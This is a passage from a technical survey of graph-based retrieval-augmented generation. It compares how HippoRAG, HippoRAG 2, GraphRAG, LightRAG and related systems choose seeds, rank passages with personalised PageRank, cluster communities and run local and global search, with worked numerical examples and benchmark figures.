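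These weights do not include node specificity, so "New York" starts with almost as much weight as "Montebello", even though it probably occurs in many more passages. HippoRAG 2 still retrieved the correct answer. It ranked the passage about Hort first, one about Horton Park in Minnesota second, and one about Montebello third, which says the village is in Rockland County. Ordinary retrieval ranked the same two passages first and second, but its third was about Hertfordshire, an English county with no connection to Hort.

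### What the choice of seeds adds to retrieval

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the three ways of choosing seeds in HippoRAG 2, along with triple matching without the filter. The table shows recall@5 in percent.

| Version | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 (triples with filter) | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| Triples without filter | 73.0 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 86.4 |
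| Names matched to nodes | 53.8 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| Whole question matched to nodes | 44.9 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 |

Neither kind of node matching used a filter, so the fairest comparison is with unfiltered triples. These beat entity matching by 11.8 points on average, so the triples account for nearly all of the full system's 12.5-point lead over entity matching.

The first HippoRAG, run with the same extractor and embedding model, averaged 73.6% on these sets. HippoRAG 2 with entity matching scores only one point higher, even though its graph includes passage nodes. Those nodes add 6.1 points to the full system, so they seem to help much only when the phrase seeds are good.

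Entity matching does slightly better than the full system on 2WikiMultiHopQA (91.2% against 90.4%), which fits the dataset's focus on named entities. The first HippoRAG also did slightly better than HippoRAG 2 on PopQA (53.8% against 51.7%), where each question is about a single named entity. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the first HippoRAG reached only 44.4%, against 78.0% for HippoRAG 2. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that matching names works well only when the questions contain the right names. This dependence on wording also matters for security, because someone who can alter a question can change where the search starts.

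HippoRAG 2's filter raises recall by only 0.7 points on average, and recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA is slightly higher without it. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026), however, reports that removing the filter lowers average answer F1 by 6.79 points. F1 and recall are not directly comparable, but the filter can affect an answer only by changing which passages the answering model reads, so it may matter more in some set-ups than the original test suggests.

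### How linking fails

The filter sometimes discards triples that the search needs. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues checked for this in the same 100 failed questions that they used to look for gaps in HippoRAG 2's graph. The triples contained no phrase from any needed passage in 7% of these cases before filtering and in 26% after. Because the filter can only remove triples, it must have discarded every matching phrase in the additional 19%. In 18% of the cases, no triples remained after filtering, so the system fell back to ordinary retrieval.

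These are shares of failed questions, not of all questions, and converting them requires knowing how often HippoRAG 2 fails. In *Breaking the Static Graph*, Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it with a weaker embedding model and retrieved every needed passage for only 30.5% of MuSiQue questions. If the original system also failed on the other 69.5%, about one question in eight would fail with an empty list. The true share is probably lower, since the original system had higher recall.

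The figures also don't measure how often the filter makes a mistake. An empty list is correct when all five triples are irrelevant. The sample also excludes every question for which the system found all the needed passages, including any where the filter removed a misleading triple or where ordinary retrieval made up for an empty list.

The filter did make a clear mistake on one of the failed questions. The question asks for the location of the district where a man who wanted to reform Bernhard Lichtenberg's religion preached a sermon before his death. All five triples were about Lichtenberg, and one stated that he was a Roman Catholic priest. His religion is the first fact the question needs, but the filter rejected all five triples. Ordinary retrieval then found three of the four needed passages but missed the one about the district, Wittenberg.

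If a system finds no seeds and has no fallback, the answering model may receive no passages. Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi (2026), in *SHREK*, tested a system that takes seeds only from names in the question and never uses ordinary retrieval. It compares each name with the graph's entities by both meaning and spelling, and keeps up to ten seeds. The seeds did not include the correct entity for 25% of the 500 MuSiQue questions used for validation. In the main tests, the system returned no passages for 22 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, 13 of 1,000 from MuSiQue, and 53 of 293 (18%) from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories.

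### Using both names and triples

Names and triples have different weaknesses, so a system can benefit from using both. Lau and colleagues extended HippoRAG 2 by adding the names in the question as extra seeds. Each name gets a weight of 0.2 divided by the number of passages that contain it, which keeps its influence well below that of the phrases from triples. The extra seeds are meant to stop the search from drifting away from the subject of the question towards nodes with many links. Removing them lowered recall@5 by 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 0.9 on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. The loss was largest, at 3.2 points, on HoVer, a set of claims that a system must check against several passages.

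Allu found a larger gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Lightfoot, which doesn't use a language model to find names. Lightfoot looks in the question for exact matches to known entity names, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. It gives each matched entity a weight of 2 divided by the number of passages that mention it, and adds these seeds to the phrases from the two triples most similar to the question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the extra seeds raised recall@5 from 85.6% to 90.7%, level with HippoRAG 2's 90.3% when both systems used the same extractor and a small embedding model. Recall on HotpotQA did not change significantly.

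Allu suggests that HippoRAG 2 previously did better than Lightfoot on 2WikiMultiHopQA because its filter removed incidental facts, such as release dates, that Lightfoot sometimes chose as seeds. That explanation fits poorly with the original ablation, in which removing the filter slightly raised recall@5 on the same dataset. However, HippoRAG 2 starts with five triples and Lightfoot with two, so one irrelevant triple does more damage in Lightfoot.

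The comparison between the two systems does not isolate the filter's effect either, because Lightfoot also reorders its passages with a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. Allu tried the same cross-encoder as a triple filter that needs less compute, reranking the 20 triples most similar to the question before choosing seeds. On the tuning questions, this lowered recall@2 by 1.5 to 1.7 points on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA when Lightfoot was already using the names, so Allu left this step out. In a later test on questions held back from tuning, the loss was 1.2 to 1.6 points.

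## Ranking passages with personalised PageRank

Once the seed nodes are chosen, the system must find the passages most closely connected to them. HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 both do this with personalised PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk visits it. Without the walk, the first HippoRAG would have found fewer of the needed passages than ordinary retrieval.

### A random walk that keeps restarting

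Personalised PageRank models a random walker that starts on a seed node. At each step, the walker follows a random edge to a neighbouring node with probability d, or jumps back to a seed with probability 1 − d. If there are several seeds, their weights determine the probability of jumping to each one. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

The walker can arrive at a node in only two ways, by a restart or along an edge. Let s(v) be the seed weight of node v, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1, and let W(u, v) be the probability that a walker who follows an edge from u ends up at v. If u has n equal edges, this is 1/n for each neighbour. The score of v is then (1 − d) × s(v), plus d times the sum of W(u, v) × p(u) over all nodes u. For all nodes at once, this is:

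p = (1 − d)s + dWᵀp

Wᵀ is the matrix W with its rows and columns swapped, so that it adds up arrivals at each node instead of departures.

Because p appears on both sides of the equation, a program computes it iteratively. It starts with a guess, such as p = s, puts that into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until the scores stop changing. Each round multiplies the total error by at most d, so ten rounds at d = 0.5 reduce it at least a thousandfold.

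The method comes from web search. The original PageRank restarts at a page chosen uniformly at random, so each page has one score regardless of the query. Haveliwala (2002), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, computed 16 sets of scores, one for each top-level category of a web directory compiled by volunteers. For each set, the walk restarted only at pages listed in that category. For each query, the system estimated how well the query fitted each category and weighted the 16 scores to match. Computing the scores in advance kept searches fast on a collection of about 120 million pages. HippoRAG can run a new walk for every question because its graph for MuSiQue has fewer than 100,000 nodes.

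Papers use the term "damping factor" in two ways. In igraph's *Personalized PageRank on a grid*, a tutorial for the software library that runs HippoRAG's walk, the walker restarts with probability 1 minus the damping factor, so the damping factor is d, the chance of continuing. Haveliwala uses the term in the same way. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues describe HippoRAG's damping factor as the chance of restarting. They set it to 0.5, where the two meanings coincide. At 0.85, the walker would follow an average of 5.7 edges between restarts under the first meaning and 0.18 under the second.

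With a restart chance of 0.5, the walker has a 25% chance of following at least two edges before restarting and a 6% chance of following at least four. Scores therefore fall quickly with distance, which could make long chains of facts hard to retrieve. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues chose 0.5 using 100 training questions from MuSiQue and report that performance was fairly robust to the setting. Haveliwala also found rankings "not very sensitive" to it, although changing the restart chance from 0.05 to 0.25 left only 57% to 78% of the top 20 pages the same, depending on the category.

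### A five-node example

Suppose the graph for the question about the Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's has five nodes. Stanford and Alzheimer's are the seeds, each with a weight of 0.5. Thomas Südhof has an edge to both. B, another Stanford professor, has an edge only to Stanford, and C, another Alzheimer's researcher, has an edge only to Alzheimer's. The walker must be able to follow edges in either direction, because a triple such as (Thomas, works at, Stanford) points from the professor to the university, while the search starts at the university.

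With d = 0.5, the scores are easy to find by hand. Stanford and Alzheimer's have the same score, x, because their positions in the graph are the same. Each passes on half of its score and divides that half equally between its two neighbours. Thomas receives x/4 from each seed, or x/2 in total, while B and C receive x/4 each. The five scores add up to 3x, which must equal 1, so x is 1/3. Repeating the formula gives the same result:

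| Round | Stanford and Alzheimer's (each) | Thomas | B and C (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Final | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Thomas scores twice as much as B or C. This follows from Haveliwala's proof that the scores for a mixture of seeds are the weighted average of the scores for each seed alone. If Stanford were the only seed, Thomas would score 0.167 and B 0.155. If Alzheimer's were the only seed, Thomas would still score 0.167, but B would score only 0.012. The averages are 0.167 for Thomas and 0.083 for B.

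The walk therefore adds up a node's connections to the seeds without requiring a connection to all of them. In a larger graph, a node very strongly connected to one seed could outrank a node connected to both.

### From phrase scores to passage scores

The first HippoRAG scores passages by multiplying the phrase scores by the phrase-count matrix. This adds up the scores of the phrases in each passage, counting each phrase as many times as it occurs. A passage that mentions Stanford and Thomas once each scores 0.333 + 0.167 = 0.500, and so does one that mentions Alzheimer's and Thomas. A passage that mentions Stanford and B scores 0.417. The two needed passages therefore rank first, although neither mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's.

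Most of each passage's score comes from the seed it mentions, and the formula does not correct for length or repetition. A passage that mentioned Stanford twice and no other entity would score 0.667 and rank above both needed passages. Repetition may have had a similar effect in the search for the footballer Alhandra's birthplace. His node has an edge to "Portuguese", and the fourth-ranked passage, about the Huguenots, mentions the Portuguese three times in an account of a fort in South America.

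Giving rare names more weight can also cause problems. With the weights from the earlier node specificity example, 0.8 for Stanford and 0.2 for Alzheimer's, Thomas's score stays at 0.167, but the passage naming Alzheimer's and Thomas drops to 0.329, below the 0.631 for the passage naming Stanford and B. Node specificity raises recall on average, but here it would rank a distractor above a passage that contains half of the evidence.

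### Passages as starting points

The first HippoRAG adds a phrase's full score to every passage that contains it, however common the phrase is. HippoRAG 2 instead ranks passage nodes by their own PageRank scores. Each phrase divides the score it passes on among all its edges, so a name found in a thousand passages adds little to any of them.

The five-node example shows a less obvious effect when we add four passage nodes, each with edges to the two phrases it names, and change nothing else. The table compares the passage scores under the two methods, leaving out for now the seed weights that HippoRAG 2 gives to passages.

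| Passage names | HippoRAG's matrix | Own score, same two seeds | Own score, Thomas as a third equal seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Thomas | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Alzheimer's and Thomas | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Stanford and B | 0.417 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| Alzheimer's and C | 0.417 | 0.050 | 0.039 |

With the original seeds, all four passages tie. Thomas still scores twice as high as B, but he has twice as many edges, so he passes no more score to each passage than B does. The needed passages rank higher only if Thomas is a seed too. Matching the question against triples can make him one, since a triple about him contains his name even though the question doesn't. This may be why passage nodes helped HippoRAG 2 so little when its seeds came only from names in the question.

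HippoRAG 2 multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by 0.05 to get its seed weight. In the search for Erik Hort's birthplace, the three phrase seeds had weights of about 1, while the passages about Hort, Horton Park and Hertfordshire had weights of 0.05, 0.031 and 0.028. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues seed all the passages because they found that this uncovered chains of evidence better than seeding only the most similar ones.

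These small weights can add up. MuSiQue has 11,656 passages, so if their average weight were 0.005, a tenth of the top passage's, they would receive about 95% of the restarts in Hort's case. Each phrase would still be a far more likely restart point than any single passage. Seeding every passage also ensures that none scores zero. In the first HippoRAG, a passage scores zero if no path connects the seeds to any of its phrases.

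Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested five values for the multiplier on 1,000 validation questions from each of two datasets. The table shows recall@5 in percent.

| Multiplier | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| 0.05 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| 0.1 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.3 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 76.4 |

They call the multiplier crucial, but changing it fiftyfold moved recall by at most 2.6 points on MuSiQue and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The pattern makes sense because larger weights make the ranking more like ordinary retrieval, which hurts recall more on multi-hop questions than on single-fact ones. The sweep doesn't include a weight of zero, so it doesn't show how much worse the system would do if it kept the passage nodes but never started from them.

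### What the walk adds

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the walk's contribution in the first HippoRAG by replacing the walk with two simpler methods. One scored passages using only the seeds, weighted by node specificity. The other also gave a little weight to each seed's direct neighbours. The table shows recall@5 in percent, with ColBERTv2 representing ordinary retrieval.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
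|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG with the walk | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| Seeds only | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 56.2 |
| Seeds and neighbours | 38.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 59.2 |
| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 65.6 |

Using the walk scores 16.7 points higher than using the seeds alone, a larger gain than from any other change the researchers tested in that system. Looking up passages that contain the question's names performs worse than ordinary retrieval on all three datasets, so HippoRAG's advantage depends on following the graph.

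Adding neighbours without the walk helps only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even there, it lowers recall@2 from 59.1% to 53.4%, which suggests that it brings in useful passages but also pushes some good ones down the list. Unlike adding neighbours, the walk can reach nodes more than one edge away, such as Lisbon District in the search for Alhandra's birthplace, and it favours nodes that several routes lead to.

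This comparison applies only to the first HippoRAG. Every version tested in the HippoRAG 2 ablations uses the walk, so the ablations don't show how much of that system's accuracy comes from the walk and how much from matching triples and passages to the question.

### Why the walk misses passages

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attributed 24 of the 100 HippoRAG errors they examined on MuSiQue to the walk. In these, the system had found the right names and extracted the right facts but ranked the wrong passages highest. One question was how many refugees moved to the European country with which emigrating Huguenots felt a kinship. The search correctly started from "European" and "Huguenots", but many passages discuss similar topics, and the walk could not use the rest of the question to choose among them.

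The walk has a larger role in the HippoRAG 2 failures. In 50 of the 100 cases that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined, at least half of the phrases linked to the question appeared in the needed passages, yet the search missed at least one of those passages. The walk may not have been at fault in every case, since the correct phrases might all come from the first passage in a long chain. Of the 100 questions, 74 needed three or four passages, and with d = 0.5 little of the score reaches the later ones.

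One of the failed questions asks for the grandmother of Philippe, Duke of Orléans. HippoRAG 2 found the passage about Philippe but missed the one about Leonora Dori, a favourite of his grandmother, Marie de' Medici. The remaining four results were about other royals and nobles. The paper prints triples about Bank of America beside this question, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check where the search started.

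A major cause of such failures is that the edges don't depend on the question. Each edge from a triple has a relation, such as "born in", but the walk ignores it and uses only the edge's fixed weight. In the first HippoRAG, two questions that contain the same names, such as "In which district was Alhandra born?" and "What position did Alhandra play?", therefore get the same ranking. HippoRAG 2 chooses its seeds using the whole question, but its edges are also fixed.

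Lau and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended. The search needs to go from Curie to her advisor, Gabriel Lippmann, and then to the École Normale Supérieure. Curie's node also has edges to general topics such as radioactivity, which often have larger weights. The search then finds the passage about Curie, which still counts towards recall@5, but moves towards those topics before reaching the university.

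Hubs, nodes with very many edges, make the drift worse. Lau and colleagues give "Nobel Prize" and "French" as examples. The walker reaches a hub often because many edges lead there, but if the hub has 1,000 edges of equal weight, the chance of taking the useful one is only 0.1%. In a connected graph with two-way edges of equal weight, a walk without restarts would spend time at each node in proportion to its number of edges, whatever the question. Restarts reduce this bias but don't remove it. *MemORAI* (2026), a paper on memory for conversational agents, similarly warns that HippoRAG 2 can rank relevant but poorly connected nodes too low.

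Synonym edges may add to the drift because they far outnumber the extracted facts. If all edges had equal weight, a walk would follow similarities between phrases far more often than facts stated in the text.

### Letting the question steer the search

One solution is to keep the walk but change W for each question, as Lau and colleagues do in CatRAG, their extension of HippoRAG 2. The system takes the seeds with the highest weights and, if a seed has too many edges, selects those whose facts are most similar to the question. A language model then reads the question and a description of each neighbour, and rates the edge to that neighbour as irrelevant, weak, high or direct. The system multiplies the edge's original weight by a number that depends on the rating, and gives a low weight to the edges it did not select. It also strengthens edges from seeds to passages that contain one of the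 filtered triples, without calling the model again.

Lau and colleagues report modest gains in recall but substantial gains in the share of questions for which the system finds every needed passage. This pattern is consistent with the changes preventing drift after the first step. However, CatRAG adjusts only edges that leave a seed. In the Curie example, the model can give more weight to the edge to Lippmann, but the edge from Lippmann to his university keeps its original weight unless Lippmann is also a seed.

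*Read the Route* (2026) keeps the same formula for the walk but lets the language model that reads the passages set both s and W over several rounds. Before the model has read anything, the restart weights come from similarity to the question, as in ordinary retrieval.

Other systems use embeddings to guide the search, which avoids calling a language model for each edge. *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (Glybovets and Makarov, 2026) describes an earlier system, QAFD-RAG, that weights the edge between nodes u and v by sim(u, v) × (1 + ¼(sim(u, q) + sim(v, q))), where q is the question and sim is a similarity score. If similarities range from 0 to 1, the question can increase an edge's weight by at most half.

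Their own method replaces the random walk with spreading activation. Each seed starts with an activation of up to 1, which spreads through the graph in three rounds. A node receives the sum of its more active neighbours' activations, multiplied by 0.7 and by the cosine similarity between its description and the question. A node with a similarity of 0.6 receives 42% of that sum, and one with a similarity of 0.1 receives 7%. The system ignores increases of 0.01 or less, so activation soon stops spreading along irrelevant branches.

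On MuSiQue, this method gave an exact match for 32.8% of questions, compared with 33.5% for QAFD-RAG and 27.5% for HippoRAG. Both did better than this method on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Compared with a version that spreads activation without using similarity to the question, adding the similarity raised F1 by 7.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and made retrieval 1.5 to 4.9 times faster. These gains may not carry over fully to PageRank because spreading activation, unlike PageRank, doesn't divide a node's activation among its edges. Without the similarity check, a hub therefore passes the same large amount to every less active neighbour.

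Similarity to the question can also mislead the search, because the entity that links two facts may have little in common with the question's wording. Liu and Wei (2026) argue in *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that relying on similarity can exclude this linking evidence and bring in incidental entities. Their system, NexusRAG, uses a graph without relations. It first links entities that occur together and have similar meanings. It then spreads scores along two routes, through sentences relevant to the question and directly between linked entities, and finally runs personalised PageRank. On part of GraphRAG-Bench, a test for graph-based systems, NexusRAG found 4.2 to 8.1 points more of the evidence than the systems it was compared with.

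### Learning how to search

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggested in the first HippoRAG paper that relations could guide the search directly. Several later systems train a graph neural network to do this or something similar. Such a network gives each node a vector and updates it over several rounds, using the vectors of the node's neighbours. *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) applies a graph neural network to a graph of entities, chunks and whole documents, with five kinds of edge.

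*QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses relations and also updates the question during the search. Suppose someone asks where the author of *The Hobbit* was born. Once the search has identified the author, it needs facts about a person, but a fixed question vector still favours passages about the book.

In QueryFlow, entities named in the question start with the question's vector and all others start at zero. In each round, an entity receives its neighbours' vectors, each multiplied element by element by a vector for the relation between them, so a "born in" edge changes a vector differently from a "wrote" edge. The system then updates the question vector using a summary of the graph's current state. The updated vector affects both the starting entities and the relation vectors in the next round.

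After the last round, QueryFlow scores each entity, divides that score by the number of documents that mention the entity, and adds up the results for the entities in each document. This resembles HippoRAG's matrix but avoids two of its weaknesses, because repeated mentions don't count and common names add little.

Huang and colleagues report that QueryFlow improves on their baselines by an average of 5.0 points in recall@10 across four multi-hop test sets, and by 8.4 points in the share of questions with every needed document in the top ten. A language model judged 69.6% of QueryFlow's answers correct, compared with 61.6% for LinearRAG and 58.0% for GFM-RAG, an earlier trained system that keeps the question vector fixed. These gains reflect the whole design, so they don't show how much the relations contribute on their own. QueryFlow also needs training questions labelled with the entities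 that support the answer, whereas HippoRAG uses existing models without further training.

*AtomicRAG* argues that reasoning over noisy relation labels is brittle, so it runs personalised PageRank on a graph with unlabelled edges. The concern is reasonable because open information extraction produces thousands of different relations, and a search for one exact label would miss the same fact worded differently. QueryFlow partly avoids this problem because its relation vectors come from a text-embedding model, so "born in" and "birthplace" should have similar vectors. However, it still depends on the extractor having found the relation.

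## Retrieving relations and community summaries instead of passages

LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG put the graph's contents into the prompt, including descriptions that a language model wrote during indexing, whereas HippoRAG uses the graph only to rank passages. Most published attacks on graph-based retrieval target the LightRAG and GraphRAG design.

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" GraphRAG summarises the collection in advance, one cluster of related entities at a time. Ranking passages better would not help with these questions, because no small set of passages answers them.

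### Descriptions of entities and relations

GraphRAG splits the documents into chunks, and a language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relations between them. HippoRAG stores a relation as a short phrase, such as "born in", but GraphRAG stores a written description of every entity and relation. Edge and colleagues give the example of a news item about a chipmaker, NeoChip, and its former owner, Quantum Systems. The model describes NeoChip as a publicly traded company specialising in low-power processors, and the relation as Quantum Systems owning NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public.

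Because extractors miss facts, GraphRAG can run the model on the same chunk more than once. According to *GraphRAG 学习笔记*, a set of Chinese study notes on the version 3 code, the program prompts the model to add whatever it missed, then asks whether anything is still missing. It repeats this until the model answers no or the number of passes reaches a set limit.

The same entity usually appears in many chunks. According to Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow*, GraphRAG merges entities that have the same name and type, and relations that have the same source and target. A language model then condenses the descriptions of each merged entity or relation into one. In the original paper, an edge's weight is the number of times the model extracted that relation.

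GraphRAG has no synonym edges, so nothing would mark the nodes "Lisbon" and "Lisbon District" as similar. Edge and colleagues argue that duplicate entities do little harm because they usually end up in the same cluster, where one summary covers them all. This argument is stronger for questions about the whole collection than for questions about one entity, because two nodes for the same town divide its relations between them, and GraphRAG's search for specific facts favours nodes with many relations.

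### Clustering the graph

GraphRAG divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. It uses the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity compares the share of edges that fall inside communities with the share expected if the edges were rewired at random and every node kept its number of edges. For a graph with m edges, it is the sum over all communities of:

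L/m − (k/2m)²

L is the number of edges inside the community, and k is the sum of its nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). If two triangles are joined by one edge, m is 7, and each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7. Treating each triangle as a community gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Treating the whole graph as one community gives 0, so the algorithm chooses the two triangles over the single community.

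Leiden starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes into neighbouring communities when that raises the score. It then checks whether each community should be split further, collapses the resulting groups into single nodes, and repeats these steps on the smaller graph. GraphRAG runs the algorithm again inside each community until the communities are small enough or the algorithm no longer splits them. This produces a hierarchy with broad topics at the top and narrow ones at the bottom.

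The community hierarchy can change between runs on the same graph, because a sparse graph can have a huge number of divisions with almost the same modularity, and a different random seed can produce a different one. Some branches also stop dividing sooner than others. Edge and colleagues describe each level as covering every node, but *ReTAG* (2025) points out that a level can omit parts of the graph whose communities stopped dividing higher up. It fixes this by copying those communities into all the levels below.

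### Summarising each community

A language model writes a report on every community, starting at the bottom of the hierarchy. If a community's descriptions don't all fit in the prompt, GraphRAG sorts the community's edges by combined degree (the sum of the degrees of an edge's two nodes), highest first. It then adds the descriptions of each edge and its nodes in that order until the prompt is full. A fact about two entities with few connections may therefore be left out of the prompt.

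For higher-level communities, GraphRAG replaces detailed descriptions with summaries it has already written when it needs to save space. Suppose a community has three parts, whose descriptions total 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, and the prompt holds 8,000. GraphRAG replaces the 6,000 tokens of descriptions with that part's summary. If the summary is 500 tokens, the total falls to 4,500, and the other two parts keep their full descriptions.

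### Local search

GraphRAG has one search method for specific questions and another for broad ones. Local search handles specific questions, such as one about the healing properties of chamomile, the example in Microsoft's *Local Search* documentation. That page leaves out the ranking rules, but Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG works step by step*, a walkthrough from the German media company, reconstructs them from the code. The search has four steps:

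1. The system chooses the entities whose descriptions have the embeddings most similar to the question's.
2. The system collects the relations of those entities, the reports on their communities, and the chunks that mention them.
3. It ranks the reports, relations and chunks separately.
4. It adds the highest-ranked items to the prompt until each kind has used up its share of the space.

The default number of entities is ten. The program fetches twice as many in case some have invalid identifiers, and 17 remained in Bertelsmann's example. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, because the comparison uses entity descriptions, a chunk's original wording affects the choice only through what the extractor produced from it.

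Mintlify's copy of the configuration guide lists a default limit of 12,000 tokens. Half of that goes to chunks of source text and 15% to community reports, leaving 4,200 tokens for entities and relations. Bertelsmann gives the reports' share as 10%.

The system lists relations between two chosen entities first, in order of combined degree. It then lists relations that link a chosen entity to an outside one, preferring outside entities with links to several chosen entities and using combined degree to break ties. Neither the question nor the relation's description affects this order.

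The search ranks community reports by how many of the chosen entities their communities contain, and breaks ties in favour of the community the model rated more important. Bertelsmann instead describes the count as the number of chunks in which those entities appear, which would favour a community with one frequently mentioned entity. Chunks about the entity most similar to the question come first.

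The question about Alhandra's birthplace shows the effect of ranking by degree. Suppose the system has chosen the entities Alhandra (6 edges), Vila Franca de Xira (12), and Portugal (300). It has not chosen Spain (250) or Lisbon District (80), each of which is linked to only one of the chosen three.

| Relation | Chosen ends | Combined degree | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhandra is a Portuguese footballer | 2 | 6 + 300 = 306 | 1 |
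| Alhandra was born in Vila Franca de Xira | 2 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 2 |
| Portugal borders Spain | 1 | 300 + 250 = 550 | 3 |
| Vila Franca de Xira is in Lisbon District | 1 | 12 + 80 = 92 | 4 |

If the prompt has room for three relations, the system keeps the border with Spain and drops the relation that answers the question. The real limit allows many more than three, but Portugal has 300 relations, each with a combined degree of at least 301, and nearly all of them would rank above the one that places the town in Lisbon District. The model might still find the answer in the source text, because Vila Franca de Xira is a chosen entity and the passage about it is a candidate for the 6,000 tokens set aside for chunks.

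In GraphRAG, Portugal's 300 edges move all of its relations up the list. HippoRAG treats well-connected nodes in nearly the opposite way, since each of the 300 neighbours would receive only a small share of Portugal's score.

Recent releases do not appear to have changed these rules. The version 3 code in *GraphRAG 学习笔记* still puts relations between chosen entities first. NewReleases' *github microsoft/graphrag v3.0.0* lists reorganised code and a new configuration layout, and the site's notes for versions 3.0.3 and 3.0.4 mainly cover data streaming and storage. Microsoft's *GraphRAG* package page now lists version 3.1.0. A new ranking method seems unlikely, because Microsoft's *GraphRAG* project page describes the software as "largely in maintenance mode" and rules out new features.

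### Global search

Global search answers questions about the whole collection without choosing entities. It takes the community summaries at one level of the hierarchy, shuffles them to spread out the relevant ones, and divides them into batches. For each batch, a language model writes partial answers to the question and scores their helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards any that score 0 and adds the rest to a final prompt, highest score first, until no more fit. The model then writes the answer from that prompt. Someone has to choose the level in advance, and lower levels offer more detail but have more summaries to process.

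Microsoft later added two variations. Its *GraphRAG* blog post on dynamic community selection describes a search that starts at the top of the hierarchy and moves down only into communities that a model rates as relevant. *Introducing DRIFT Search* describes a search that uses community reports to get an initial answer and local search to follow up on details.

### LightRAG's two levels

*Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes LightRAG as a lightweight version of GraphRAG that extracts entities and relations and retrieves them using short descriptions. LightRAG has no communities. For each question, a language model writes keywords at two levels. Low-level keywords name specific things, and high-level keywords name broader themes. For the question about a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's, the low-level keywords might be "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's",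 and a high-level keyword might be "neuroscience research".

LightRAG then runs two searches in parallel. The first matches the low-level keywords to entities and adds those entities' relations. The second matches the high-level keywords to relations and adds the entities at both ends. The second search could find the relation between Thomas Südhof and Alzheimer's directly, although the question doesn't name him. HippoRAG 2 has a similar advantage because it matches questions to triples.

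In the code that Neo4j's *Under the Covers With LightRAG* examines, the system also sorts relations by degree, using the combined degree of the two entities each relation connects, and breaks ties by the relation's weight. A weak relation between two well-connected entities therefore ranks above a strong one between two entities with few connections. The weight is a score that a language model gave the relation's strength during extraction, and Neo4j, a graph-database company, calls it an educated guess.

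LightRAG can also retrieve source text. *Aligning Vision to Language* (2025), which uses LightRAG to build graphs from image descriptions, reports that the system combines both kinds of keyword with a vector search over text chunks.

### Answering from text that a model wrote

An example from Edge and colleagues shows how an extraction error can get into an answer. A news item reports that Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has now gone public. It doesn't say that Quantum Systems gave up ownership, and a parent company can keep most of the shares after a listing, but the model described Quantum Systems as a firm that "previously owned" NeoChip. Edge and colleagues treat extraction as a form of summarising and acknowledge that it may produce relations that aren't explicit in the text.

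HippoRAG's answering model would read only the news item, but in GraphRAG's local search the model reads the mistaken description as evidence. The prompt may also include the news item, since half the space is for source text. But the news item doesn't establish ownership, so the model has little reason to prefer it to the description, which gives a definite but wrong answer.

Global search offers no such check because its prompts contain no source text. The mistake could pass from the original description into the merged one, then into a community report, a report on a larger community, a partial answer and the final answer. A language model writes the text at each stage without having to check the news item. A person could trace the mistake, because GraphRAG instructs the model to cite the records behind each point in a report, and each relation is stored with the chunks it came from.

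Rewriting can also remove errors. Liang and colleagues report that when an extractor's input contains both a false statement and the original text, it tends to write an accurate description. The extractor may also leave the false statement out of the graph, but it can also omit a true one, and global search then cannot find that fact.

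## Accuracy and cost compared with ordinary retrieval

HippoRAG 2 usually beats ordinary retrieval by a few points on questions that require several facts, and the two are close on single-fact questions. It uses about three times as many language-model tokens per question as ordinary retrieval, in addition to the tokens used to build the graph. GraphRAG and LightRAG use many more tokens than HippoRAG 2 and are usually less accurate on specific questions.

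### The first HippoRAG

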